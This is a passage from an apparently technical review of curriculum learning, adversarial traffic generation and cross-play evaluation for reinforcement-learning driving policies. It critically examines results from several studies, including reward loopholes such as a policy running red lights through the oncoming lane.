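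For comparison, Abouelazm and colleagues trained the same ego network for the same number of iterations among CARLA's rule-based cars. They tested both policies at three junctions that neither had trained on:

| Test traffic | Success: curriculum / baseline | Collisions: curriculum / baseline | Timeouts: curriculum / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own cars | 72% / 76% | 21% / 3% | 0% / 18% |
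| Teacher, *λ* = 1 | 65% / 43% | 31% / 38% | 4% / 18% |
| Teacher, *λ* = 0 | 45% / 47% | 53% / 53% | 0% / 0% |
| Teacher, *λ* = −1 | 40% / 41% | 58% / 59% | 0% / 0% |

The curriculum policy collided seven times as often in CARLA's traffic, although the paper's text describes it as safer there. It also earned a lower average reward (0.16 against 0.59), but it drove faster (2.21 m/s against 1.35 m/s).

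The baseline mostly waited for the junction to empty, which Abouelazm and colleagues call an exploitative policy. Waiting was sensible in this set-up because each episode began with eight surrounding cars, which disappeared on reaching their destinations, so it usually worked unless time ran out. The policy therefore learned to avoid rule-following drivers rather than, as one might expect, to rely on them. How much a policy loses by waiting can evidently matter as much as *q*.

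In neutral and hostile traffic, the two policies succeeded about equally often, even though the curriculum policy appears to have had the advantage of being tested with the teacher it trained with. The test scores match those from the training evaluation, which suggests that the teacher was the same. Waiting also stopped working as a defence. At *λ* = −1, the baseline never ran out of time but crashed in 59% of episodes, as one would expect if the teacher's cars drove into it while it waited. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable, since the reward does nothing to prevent unsolvable scenes.

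The curriculum policy had not fully mastered helpful traffic either, since its 65% success at *λ* = 1 is below the 75% it needed to move on during training, although it may have done better at the junctions it trained on. The baseline never trained with the teacher's cars, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of lowering *λ* step by step from the effect of training with a variety of drivers. Testing a policy trained on a constant mix of all nine levels would have separated the two.

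### Searching for useful scenes

*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* also uses CARLA's junctions without traffic lights, and its policy drives from camera images. The curriculum varies the road layout and the number, type, speed and lane position of other road users, but not their willingness to yield.

The program keeps a library of up to 1,000 scenes. On 80% of turns it draws 32 of them, trains the policy on them, and makes two random edits to produce new versions. An edit might add a motorcycle, change a car's speed or give the ego vehicle a different destination. On the other turns it generates scenes from scratch. A new scene enters the library only if its positive value loss exceeds the lowest score already there. The draw gives 70% of its weight to a scene's score and 30% to how long the scene has gone unused, so that old scores are kept up to date.

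The experiment compared the adaptive policy with one trained on random scenes and another trained on a fixed set. The test scenes were random, took place at unfamiliar junctions and had no adversary. At half the maximum traffic density, the adaptive policy succeeded in 80% of test scenes, against 71% for random training and 45% for the fixed set. At full density the figures were 56%, 35% and 16%, so its lead over random training grew from 9 percentage points to 21. The adaptive policy was also slightly faster than the randomly trained one at full density, at 2.27 m/s against 1.95, so it did not reduce collisions merely by driving slowly.

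Part of this advantage may come from learning faster early on. Halfway through training, the curriculum-trained policy succeeded in 50% of dense scenes and the randomly trained one in 12%. By the end the gap had narrowed from 38 points to 21, and a longer run might have narrowed it further. The curriculum's scenes also became more crowded than the random ones as training went on, so its policy had more practice in dense traffic, where it gained most. Comparing it with a policy trained on random scenes with the same average crowding would show how much the scoring rule itself contributed.

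*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* tested the idea on far more data. It used GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of recorded Waymo street scenes at once, and trained every car by self-play for two billion steps. The baselines were random sampling and four simple orderings, which favoured scenes with many, few, fast or widely spaced cars.

With 1,000 training scenes, the curriculum reached 99% success a billion steps sooner than random sampling and cut the training time by 77%. Scoring the scenes added only about 1% to the running time. With 10,000 scenes, the best rules needed over 55% fewer steps than random sampling, and with 80,000 they needed 72% fewer.

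The 99% result gives little evidence of how the policy handles long negotiations at a junction, because the test recordings contain only about one second of driving after the start. Each car's goal is its last recorded position, so most test goals are very close, while training goals are up to eight seconds away. The saving is probably real, because the policy also learned faster with the curriculum on the training scenes. The other cars in the success tests were copies of the policy, and no adversary took part in training or testing.

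Adaptive scoring gave little benefit in several comparisons. One rule, which scores scenes by how much better or worse their outcomes are than expected, barely beat random sampling with 1,000 scenes. Cars in this simulator keep driving after a collision, so each crash penalty adds to a scene's score and the rule keeps selecting scenes with many crashes. With 80,000 scenes, favouring crowded scenes worked as well as the best adaptive rule, although it had been much slower with 1,000.

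The curricula also made the driving less humanlike. On a standard measure of similarity to recorded drivers, the randomly trained policy scored 0.689 and the curriculum policies scored between 0.628 and 0.657, mainly because their positions relative to the road edge were less like those of human drivers. Two of the seven rules chose scenes where the policy differed most from the human driver, but these did not help. They changed which scenes the policy practised, but the reward still depended only on reaching goals without crashing or leaving the road.

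In a further test, the other cars replayed their logged trajectories regardless of what the policy did. The gap in overall similarity widened, with random training scoring 0.669 and the curricula 0.556–0.624. On the collision part of the score, random training got 0.769 and the curricula 0.749–0.768, so there is no sign that choosing scenes by score made the policy better at dealing with cars that don't respond to it.

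Self-play makes the loop harder to run. When an update improves some cars, their paths change and other cars in the scene must respond, so a scene that seemed finished can become difficult again. The remedy in the study was to spread training over more scenes instead of concentrating on the few with the highest scores.

Learnability is also biased when a scene contains many learning cars. If one car out of two fails, *p* is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. If one car out of twenty fails, *p* is 0.95 and the score is about 0.05, so one failure counts about five times as much in the two-car scene. This explains why the success-based rules drifted towards scenes with few cars, while the best-return rule drifted towards crowded ones. A developer who wants more practice at dense merges has reason to choose the best-return rule.

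### Keeping attacks solvable and realistic

Selecting from recorded or random scenes limits how dangerous the traffic can get. An adversary has no such limit, so it needs an incentive to leave the ego vehicle a way out. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Waabi, provides this incentive by requiring the adversary to survive its own attacks.

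Each scene runs twice from the same starting positions. In one run, the teacher drives a few cars and tries to make the student's cars collide. In the other, the teacher drives every car, including those the student had, and tries to avoid all collisions. Its reward is

$$C_{\text{student}}-C_{\text{teacher}}+\beta\times\text{realism}.$$

*C*<sub>student</sub> is the number of the student's cars that collide in the shared run, and *C*<sub>teacher</sub> is the number of cars that collide when the teacher drives them all. The realism term rewards staying close to the recorded human paths in both runs.

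Suppose the teacher cuts in and hits one student car, then shows in its own run that the car could have braked in time. Leaving realism aside, the teacher earns 1 − 0 = 1. If the crash was unavoidable, it earns 1 − 2 = −1, because both cars in the crash count against it in its own run, and it would have done better not to attack. The difference works like regret, with the teacher's own drive used in place of the best possible one.

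The teacher could still exploit the setup by attacking harder when the student is driving than when the teacher itself has to escape. Zhang and colleagues therefore record the attacking cars' actions in one run and replay them in the other. They also split the teacher into two networks, one that attacks and one that demonstrates the escape, so that the demonstrator has no information the student lacks.

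Training took place in a lightweight simulation of recorded highway and city traffic. Because the simulation's equations are differentiable, the method could adjust both networks without PPO, by tracing each collision back through the steps that led to it. The test of the highway policy used more than 100 hand-designed emergencies, such as sudden cut-ins and hard braking. Scripted cars, rather than the training adversary, caused these emergencies.

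| Training method | Collisions in emergencies | Collisions in ordinary highway scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded drivers | 40.4% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary self-play | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| Adversary that optimises each attack separately | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.2% | 0.0% |

This is better evidence than the teacher's tests in CARLA, because the policy improved against drivers it had not encountered in training and did not get worse in ordinary traffic.

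A follow-up experiment removed parts of the teacher's reward. When the teacher no longer had to survive its own attacks, the student's collision rate fell from 8.8% to 2.1% in emergencies but rose from zero to 1.75% in ordinary highway scenes, because the student made extreme evasive manoeuvres when nothing was wrong. Removing both safeguards against cheating had a similar effect, with collision rates of 1.3% in emergencies and 0.29% in ordinary scenes. Impossible attacks produced a policy that did better in the stress test and worse on a normal road. A developer who tested only emergencies would therefore have picked the policy that overreacts in ordinary driving. Removing the realism term raised the student's collision rate in emergencies above 16%.

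Zhang and colleagues used the trained teacher to create practice data for two complete driving systems that work from laser scans and learn from an expert's demonstrations, not from rewards. One crashed in 51% of the emergencies after training on conventional adversarial data and in none after training on the teacher's data. But its distance on ordinary highways fell from 467 metres per scene to 300, while the expert covered 483. Training directly on the emergency scenes slowed it just as much. The other system avoided every crash in the emergencies and still drove about as far as the expert.

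Mei and colleagues instead use a separate, rule-based expert to judge attacks. They use MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, with 382 recorded Waymo scenes for training and 98 for testing. A generator proposes 32 possible paths for a nearby car, and the expert drives the ego vehicle against each. The expert brakes for threats from the front or side and accelerates away from threats behind if the road ahead is clear. A path passes if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. Mei and colleagues then adjust the generator to favour the kinds of path that pass.

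This cut the number of unsolvable attacks from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The attacks stayed about as tight, with an average shortest time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after.

Training on solvable attacks instead of unconstrained ones lowered the crash rate only slightly in normal traffic. In adversarial traffic, it lowered the rate from 35.8% to 33.3%, compared with 40.3% for a policy trained only on log replay. The ranges across training runs overlap here too, so the benefit of solvability is plausible but not well established.

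A large difference would have been surprising, because the expert could already survive 96% of the unconstrained attacks. Impossible attacks may have made up more than 4% of those in training, since the program picks the path most likely to cause a crash. Still, the experiment compared mostly solvable attacks with almost entirely solvable ones, so it doesn't contradict the larger effect that Zhang and colleagues found when their teacher had no incentive to make its scenarios solvable.

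The expert is also an imperfect test of whether an attack is solvable. It has access to where every other car will go over the next few moments, and the policy doesn't. Some attacks may pass only because the expert brakes before any visible sign of danger. In the terms of the crossing example, these attacks are solvable but give no cue. The expert's simple rules may also fail in scenes that a more skilful driver could handle.

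The second half of the method chooses which scenes to practise. Driving the current policy through the whole library would take too long, so every 25,000 steps a separate network predicts the policy's chance of success in each scene. The network receives the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 fixed situations, which summarise how it currently drives. It also receives the actions the policy would take at important moments from an earlier drive through the scene. In the tenth of cases where the network predicted the lowest chance of success, the policy failed 88.5% of the time.

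Mei and colleagues compared this with three other ways of choosing, all using the solvable attacks:

| How the program chose scenes | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Steps to get below 16% in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 693,000 |
| By a fixed difficulty ranking | 14.7% | 35.5% | 876,000 |
| By the policy's past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 913,000 |
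| By predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,000 |

Two of the three curricula were no better than choosing at random, and policies trained with them learned more slowly. One of the two adapted to the policy's past results, and Mei and colleagues suggest it did poorly because those results lag behind a policy that keeps changing. That may be right, but their predictor also receives value estimates from two expert policies trained beforehand, so some of its advantage may come from what those experts had learned about dangerous situations rather than from better timing.

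The paper does not name the generator behind its adversarial test scenes. If the same generator was used in training, the results on those scenes favour policies trained against it. The normal scenes avoid this problem, and the gain from predicted failure was larger on them.

### Turning failed tests into training data

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) feeds crashes from tests with adversarial traffic back into training. Companies often run such tests on a finished policy and only file the crashes as incident reports. The experiments used recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset, with surrounding traffic generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic paths step by step.

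Their scoring rule picks attackers instead of scenes. The policy first drives through a scene in normal traffic. At each moment the program gives every pair of road users a risk between 0 and 1, based on their time to collision (TTC):

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau-\mathrm{TTC})/\beta}}.$$

With *τ* = 3 seconds and *β* = 1 second, chosen here for illustration, two cars one second from colliding get 0.88 and two cars six seconds from colliding get 0.05. The program finds the groups of cars with the highest total risk and counts how many of these groups each car belongs to. A language model then rules out cars that could not plausibly reach the ego vehicle's path, such as parked ones. The remaining cars with the highest counts become the attackers. While the diffusion model generates the scene, the program steers the attackers towards a collision and keeps the rest of the traffic close to normal.

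A setting *η* controls how strongly it steers. The plan is to start with a low *η*, update the policy on the resulting crashes, then look for new weaknesses and raise *η* in later rounds. The choice of attackers adapts to the policy, while the strength of the attacks follows a schedule.

Guo and colleagues improved a rule-based planner that follows a map of the lanes. The planner learned from corrective supervision, using the attacks as examples of what to fix, rather than by trial and error for a reward. The results are therefore evidence about adversarial training data in general, and only indirectly about reinforcement learning.

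On the scenes used for tuning, failures fell by 100% at *η* = 1 and by 43% at *η* = 2. On scenes the planner had not seen, they fell by 30% to 37.5%. These reductions are relative to the original planner's failure rate, so a 50% failure rate on unseen scenes would drop to between 31% and 35%. The smaller gain on unseen scenes suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the tuning set, which the team had also used to choose the training settings.

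The test scenes were new, but the same generator produced the attacks in training and testing. The only baseline was the planner before the extra training. Guo and colleagues did not train another copy of the planner with the same amount of correction on ordinary scenes or on attacks from a simpler generator, and either could have produced some of the gain.

The tests may also have been small. In a separate comparison of three driving policies, nearly all the reported collision rates are multiples of 1/35, which suggests about 35 runs per policy. If the tests after fine-tuning were of similar size, a 30% reduction could be a difference of only a few crashes.

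The acceleration figures are harder to interpret. The planner's mean acceleration rose by 27% on the tuning scenes at *η* = 1 but fell by 98% and 131% on the unseen scenes at the two attack strengths. Guo and colleagues use this measure as a proxy for evasive effort and conclude that the planner dodged aggressively in familiar scenes and drove more conservatively in new ones.

The measure is probably a signed average, in which braking counts as negative, because a quantity that is never negative cannot fall by more than 100%. For acceleration along the road, such an average is the change in speed over the run divided by the run's duration. A car that brakes hard from 10 m/s to 2 m/s and then speeds up to 10 m/s again averages zero, the same as a car that cruises at 10 m/s throughout. A fall of 131% could mean a change from 0.10 to −0.03 m/s², in which case the planner used to end its runs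 slightly faster than it began them and now ends them slightly slower.

That would fit a more cautious planner, but it doesn't show how hard the planner braked or swerved. It also doesn't show whether the planner now crashes less because it responds better to attacks or because it slows down for everyone. The planner's average speed and progress in ordinary traffic would help distinguish these explanations.

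## Evaluations against traffic the policy did not train with

Cross-play can show whether a policy depends on other drivers to brake. The tester keeps the policy fixed, changes only the surrounding agents, and compares the scores. If collisions rise with agents that don't respond to the car, the policy may have relied on the original agents to brake.

Ranking policies by collisions alone would put the most cautious one first, since a policy that always waits at the crossing never crashes with any driver. The tester therefore also has to record how often each policy gets across and how long it takes.

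The choice of new agents determines what the test can detect. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* repeated its self-play training five times and then mixed cars from different runs. Mixing them barely changed the success rate, which was about 88% at one checkpoint with or without mixing. The success rate fell when the other cars replayed human drives instead. The study attributes this drop to merges that assumed the other driver would reciprocate.

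Partners from another run are a weak test of whether a policy relies on cooperation, because they may all brake for the ego vehicle in the same way. They can still reveal habits peculiar to one run. For instance, the cars in Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues' study did much worse with partners from separate runs. In the new-cities study, training kept every run close to a policy that imitated human drivers, which probably gave the resulting policies similar habits.

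### Half an hour of human driving

In their 2026 work on adding a little human data to self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues tested policies in self-play traffic, log replay of human drivers, and IDM traffic. Unlike their 2025 policy, these policies have memory.

The hardest test used the 200 scenes, out of 10,000, in which the human driver's path crossed other paths most often. Each policy drove each scene ten times. A "map" in the table is one recorded street scene used in training, with its road layout and starting positions.

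| Training | Collisions, IDM | Collisions, human replay | At fault, IDM | At fault, human replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 10 maps | 46.6% | 50.1% | 42.8% | 46.2% |
| Self-play, 50,000 maps | 7.6% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of human driving | 5.6% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The number of maps affected the collision rate far more than the kind of traffic did. Going from 10 maps to 50,000 cut the rate by about 40 percentage points in both IDM and replay traffic. With 50,000 maps, switching from IDM to replay traffic raised it by 1.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

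These scenes contain many crossing paths, where even IDM cars barely respond, so this comparison probably changes *q* much less than one would expect from its labels. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the policy hardly relied on other cars to brake.

On 10,000 randomly chosen scenes, the policy trained without human data collided in 1.0% of cases when driving among copies of itself and 2.7% when driving among replayed humans. Training with 30 minutes of human driving data lowered these rates to 0.2% and 2.0%. When only at-fault collisions were counted, the human data narrowed the gap between the two settings from about 1.5 percentage points to as little as 0.2.

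The 30 minutes consist of 200 nine-second recordings of a person driving a Waymo car. A separate network first learns to imitate this driving, but it finishes only 37% of replayed scenes without colliding or leaving the road. Self-play then proceeds as usual, except that the policy is penalized when its action probabilities differ from the imitator's. The policy still learns from the reward how to reach its goal, while the penalty discourages ways of getting there that a person would rarely choose.

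The policy trained with human data drives more patiently than the one trained without it. It keeps longer gaps, yields more at junctions and takes 6.4 seconds to finish an average scene instead of 3.8. Its at-fault collisions are also milder, with 2.0% changing the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% for the policy trained without human data.

The benefit was less clear among IDM cars. In the 200 hard scenes, human data reduced collisions but left the share of fully successful drives at 89%, so more drives must have ended off the road or short of the goal. Among replayed humans, the share of successful drives rose from 91% to 93%. The human data may have helped the policy handle human movements more than unfamiliar drivers in general.

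Cornelisse and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They trained policies directly among replayed human drivers, and these policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of cases in that traffic. When copies of the policy drove every car, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. Training only with unresponsive traffic thus left the policies weaker in responsive traffic, which is a reason to keep some responsive drivers in any schedule. The test was harsh, though, because none of the copies had trained with cars that reacted to them.

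### Parking among three kinds of partner

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoPark*, used self-play to train cars to park in six invented car parks. They then tested the policy in scenes from recordings of real ones. A car succeeds if it comes to rest within 0.8 metres of the centre of its assigned space and within 10 degrees of the right angle. These are the results for one set of recordings:

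| Other cars | Success | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, slowing for the ego vehicle | 84.7% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Log replay | 79.7% | 6.0% | 14.3% |
| Copies of the policy | 80.4% | 3.6% | 16.0% |

The three settings rank differently by success than by collisions. IDM cars follow their recorded routes and slow down for the ego vehicle, which makes parking easy. Each copy of the policy has to park in its own space and competes for room in the aisle, so conflicts are more common. But both cars in a conflict can yield, so fewer conflicts end in a crash. The ego vehicle is then more likely to run out of time, which presumably explains most of the last column.

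Across five training runs, success varied by about 1.5 points and collisions by about 0.7, so not all of these differences are reliable. The success rates with replayed cars and with copies are too close to distinguish, as are the collision rates with IDM cars and with copies. The rise in collisions from 4.1% to 6.0% under log replay is better evidence that the policy benefited from other cars slowing down.

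Unfamiliar traffic could also have contributed to that rise. Wei and colleagues found the opposite pattern in another planner, which had learned by imitating recordings from the same car parks. It crashed in 10.5% of episodes among IDM cars but only 5.8% among replayed ones. The replayed cars did not react to the planner, which can hardly have helped it, so it probably did better because they moved as they had in its training data. A change in score can therefore reflect how familiar the traffic is as well as how much the other cars help the planner.

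Wei and colleagues also tested the training curriculum, which moved from sparse to crowded car parks. When they replaced it with an even mix of three crowding levels, the success rate among IDM cars fell from 84.7% to about 70%. They think the crowded scenes were too hard for a policy that had not yet learned to navigate. However, the curriculum drew half of its scenes from the most crowded level and the even mix drew a third, so the two training schemes differed in content as well as order.

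### Eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents BehaviorBench, a larger cross-play test that places one ego vehicle in recorded Waymo scenes with eight kinds of traffic. Four are IDM cars, log replay, a self-play policy trained with PPO, and SMART, a model that imitates recorded drivers. Three more are aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, produced by one network with different reward weights. The last is a mixture of those three.

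A drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort, alignment with the lane and distance from the lane's centre. The table gives average scores out of 100 for 1,000 scenes with many interactions. PDM, in the second row, is a rule-based planner that compares 15 IDM plans at different speeds and follows the best one.

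| Ego vehicle | Self-play traffic | IDM | SMART | Log replay | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 20.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| PDM | 29.2 | 24.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 8.4 |
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| SMART | 33.8 | 28.1 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 10.0 |

The self-play policy did best in self-play traffic and worst in log replay. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that such policies overfit to the agents they train with, but the scores alone are weak evidence for this. The IDM planner has no training partners to overfit to, yet its score fell by 41% from self-play traffic to log replay, slightly more than the self-play policy's 38%. Self-play traffic seems easier for most planners.

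The collision results support the conclusion better. The self-play policy caused the fewest collisions in self-play traffic, substantially more in every other kind, and the most in log replay. Over 100 billion steps of training, its at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero in self-play traffic and about ten times higher among IDM cars, with no steady improvement. A more detailed reward that included comfort and lane-keeping widened the gap.

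The policy also caused more collisions with unfamiliar drivers who do respond to it, so unfamiliarity must explain part of the rise. Its particularly poor result in log replay, where the other cars do not respond, suggests that reliance on their cooperation added to the problem. SMART's results also fit an effect of familiarity, since it learned from human recordings and scored highest when the other cars replayed them.

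Cautious traffic was harder than aggressive traffic for all four planners. PDM scored 20.8 among aggressive drivers and 8.4 among cautious ones. Slow, careful cars block the road, and PDM can't change lanes to get around them. A driver who readily yields can still be in the way, so a planner's score doesn't necessarily fall as *q* falls. In *CounterPlay*, a self-play policy trained with varied reward weights even scored higher in log replay (55.7) than among IDM cars (49.0).

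Distelzweig and colleagues also combined PDM with the self-play policy. PDM drives unless all 15 of its plans fail. If they do, the self-play policy proposes several actions, and the program checks each one over the next second, assuming that every other car keeps its speed and direction. The combination scored 52.4 in log replay and 74.0 in self-play traffic, compared with 37.1 and 59.5 for the self-play policy alone. It did slightly worse only among cautious drivers.

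This suggests that a policy can gain from a planner that does not count on anyone yielding, even when other cars do respond. But the program also ranks the proposed actions with the benchmark's scoring rule, which rewards comfort and good lane position, so some of the improvement probably comes from that ranking.

### Who caused the collision?

Cornelisse and colleagues use an at-fault rule meant to excuse the ego vehicle when a replayed car hits it from behind. The ego vehicle counts as at fault only if the other vehicle was in front of it at impact and the ego vehicle was moving towards it.

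On the 10,000 random scenes, 30 minutes of human data cut all collisions with replayed traffic by about a quarter, from 2.7% to 2.0%, but cut collisions classed as at-fault under the rule by two thirds, from 2.1% to 0.7%. Collisions classed as not at fault therefore rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. A likely reason is that a car that waits more spends more time in the path of vehicles that will not stop for it.

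The rule can also excuse bad driving. If the ego vehicle cuts in sharply and the replayed car behind hits it, the rule assigns the ego vehicle no fault because the other car was not in front. Yet log replay ought to expose cut-ins that work only if someone brakes. The opposite error occurs when a replayed car swerves into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. The rule may then assign fault to the ego vehicle for a crash it had almost no chance of avoiding.

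Nearly all of these crashes are avoidable at the start of the replayed scene. When Cornelisse and colleagues put the human driver's own actions back into the simulator, the car had no collisions, and its collision rate was 0.4% when they rounded those actions to the ones available to the policy. A crash becomes unavoidable later, once the policy has put the car somewhere the human wasn't. A better rule might be to rewind each crash to the last moment at which the ego vehicle could have escaped, and check whether it could have seen the danger by then.

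### Costs that other drivers absorb

Responsive traffic causes the opposite problem. In the merging example at the start, an IDM car brakes at 6.5 m/s² because the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it. The ego vehicle reaches its goal, and the test records a success. BehaviorBench would not lower the ego vehicle's score for the other car's emergency stop, since the comfort term covers only the ego vehicle.

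*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* found that its policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation, even though they negotiated junctions without collisions in specially constructed scenes. Counting the ego vehicle's crashes is not enough to find this fault, so a test could also report the hardest braking that the ego vehicle forces on others and how long it delays them. *CounterPlay* leaves the measurement of other vehicles' outcomes to future work.

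Responsive traffic can also lower the score of good driving. Wu and colleagues list a score of 82.05 out of 100 for an ego vehicle that follows its human driver's recorded path in nuPlan's reactive mode. The path gets 99.3 for progress and 98.9 for comfort, but only 85.7 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The benchmark must therefore have recorded an at-fault collision in at least 14% of scenes. As in the *CaRL* test described earlier, the recorded path no longer fitted the traffic.

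The TerraZero policy scores 94.19 on the same test. Its 12-point lead over the recorded human driving does not show that it drives better than the human, because the policy could respond to the simulated cars and the recording could not. The recording's score also depends on the simulation set-up, and *CaRL* measured 80.3 for it. A difference of a point or two between policies tested by separate teams may therefore come from differences in set-up.

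## Failure analyses: reliance, hesitation and reward loopholes

A collision rate shows how often a policy fails, but finding out why requires watching the failures one at a time. The fullest account of this kind is *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, published in August 2026 by a team at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The team followed Gigaflow's self-play recipe and aimed eventually to put the policy in a real car in Tartu.

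### The Tartu policies

The training map covers 436 km of the city's lanes. As in Gigaflow, every simulated driver gets its own reward weights for the episode. Hitting another vehicle at a speed of *v* metres per second costs

$$C\,(1+0.1v),$$

where the simulator picks *C* at random between 0 and 1 for each driver. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. A driver with *C* = 0.05 that crashes at 10 m/s therefore loses only 0.1, less than half the value of its next waypoint, and carries on driving. A driver with *C* = 1 loses 2, and the crash ends its episode. For the tests, the team set *C* to 1.

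The two policies have about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, and they drive worse. In Waymax they collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Some of their faults may therefore come from generally weak driving rather than from self-play, although larger models made little difference in the team's early trials.

The team inspected 56 failures in Waymax, where IDM controlled the other cars:

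| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| A vehicle appeared in front of the ego vehicle or inside it | 20% |
| The ego vehicle drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| The ego vehicle turned sharply away from the edge and its rear end hit it | 14% |
| A car ahead or to the side braked, and the ego vehicle hit it | 14% |
| The ego vehicle left too little room when passing | 13% |
| The ego vehicle moved into another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hit it | 11% |
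| Other | 10% |

The team concludes that its policies relied too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. The clearest support in this list is the 11% of cases, about six, in which the ego vehicle invaded another lane. In self-play, the driver in that lane would probably have slowed down, but an IDM car in Waymax keeps to its recorded path and brakes mainly for what is already ahead of it. Poor steering could also have caused these crashes, as it presumably caused most of the crashes into the road edge, and a recording would look much the same either way.

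The team also doesn't say how it picked these 56 failures. If it ran the same 44,097 scenes as Gigaflow, the better policy had roughly 970 collisions. Even if the 56 were a random sample, six cases would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 21%.

### Who gives way

The team also built 63 scenes in which a main-road car and a side-road car would collide at a junction or roundabout if neither changed speed. A line across the side road marks where that car should give way. The policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But the main-road car gave way in 37 scenes (59%), although it had priority. That is close enough to half that priority may have played no part. When the team hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene.

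The cars had learned to avoid each other, but not by a rule that human drivers follow. A human on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait, but in 37 of the 63 scenes the side-road car went first. That driver would have had to brake, and the tests don't show whether the side-road car would notice in time if they didn't. Rerunning the scenes with the main-road car holding its speed would answer this, because a policy that counts on the other car to yield would crash in up to 37 of them, while one that watches the other car would wait.

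In the last tenth of training, 49% of collisions involved at least one driver with *C* below 0.1. Because *C* is spread evenly, only 19% of random pairs include such a driver, so these pairs crashed about four times as often as other pairs. The other driver's *C* made little difference. The team suggests that avoiding a collision takes effort from both drivers. Alternatively, careful drivers may have come to expect help from the other driver, or careless drivers may crash repeatedly because a collision removes only drivers with *C* of at least 0.5.

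About one in ten training drivers had *C* below 0.1, so these policies practised with a constant share of careless drivers. If the policies still relied on cooperation, that share may be too small, or the careless drivers may have given way most of the time anyway, since even a small penalty is worth avoiding when giving way loses them little reward.

The pedestrians in training walked along fixed paths and never reacted to cars. In 64 tests with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk, the car let the pedestrian go first in 85%, usually by passing behind them. When the pedestrian stood waiting at the roadside, the car stopped in only 39% of tests. This training seems to have taught the policy to time its path around pedestrians, but not to yield to those waiting to cross. Training with unresponsive cars could well have the same effect.

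### Reward loopholes

The Tartu policies learned to run red lights without a penalty by driving through the oncoming lane, a fault that doesn't depend on other drivers. The training simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalises a car for crossing it, but the line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policies could drive around it. The team inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this behaviour. In the rest, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA penalises in some cases where the training simulator doesn't.

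Tougher traffic would not close this loophole. If oncoming cars refused to yield, the policy would learn to use their lane only when it was empty. A schedule that lowers *q* whenever the policy succeeds could reward the trick, because a car that runs the light and reaches its goal without a collision counts as a success. The team proposes penalising driving through the junction on red, whichever lane the car uses.

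The reward also included nothing about stopping at stop signs. The team watched 117 violations. In 62%, the ego vehicle had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. Less responsive traffic might reduce this last group, but it gives the policy no incentive to stop at an empty junction.

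### Hesitation after 100 billion steps

The Tartu policies could also be too hesitant. On some CARLA routes, the ego vehicle pulled out to pass a car, met an oncoming one and stopped. The oncoming car stopped too, and neither moved again. Standoffs like this, together with tight turns that the car failed to complete, blocked it in 17% of scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed 33% of Gigaflow's infractions in CARLA to gridlock caused by CARLA's own cars. The Tartu team, by contrast, holds its policy partly responsible for its standoffs. Because a standoff involves two cars and each team was judging its own policy, the division of blame depends partly on who did the analysis.

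*CounterPlay* (September 2026) mainly tries to fix hesitation. The researchers started with a policy that had trained for 100 billion steps of self-play among drivers with varied reward weights. They tested it in BehaviorBench's 1,000 interactive scenes, once with each of the eight kinds of traffic, for a total of 8,000 drives. The policy ran out of time in 23.1% of them, caused a collision in 3.8% and had a collision that wasn't its fault in 4.5%. Another billion steps of ordinary self-play fixed only 4.9% of the timeouts. A policy that keeps waiting in the same situation gets little experience of what would happen if it went.

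*CounterPlay* gives it that experience by going back to a moment before the failure:

1. After a failure, the program looks through saved states from between 0.5 and 6 seconds earlier. It picks the latest one at which the value network's forecast was still at least halfway between its peak and its level at the failure. If the forecast peaked at 0.8 and ended at 0.2, it picks the last saved state with a forecast of 0.5 or more.
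2. From there it reruns the scene once in the original driving style and five times in styles from cautious to aggressive. The other cars react each time.
3. It keeps a retry only if the ego vehicle reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that would not have done so, or not as early, in the original style.
4. It runs the best retry again with fresh random draws, and discards it if it fails this time.
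5. It trains the policy, in its normal style, to imitate the successful retry.

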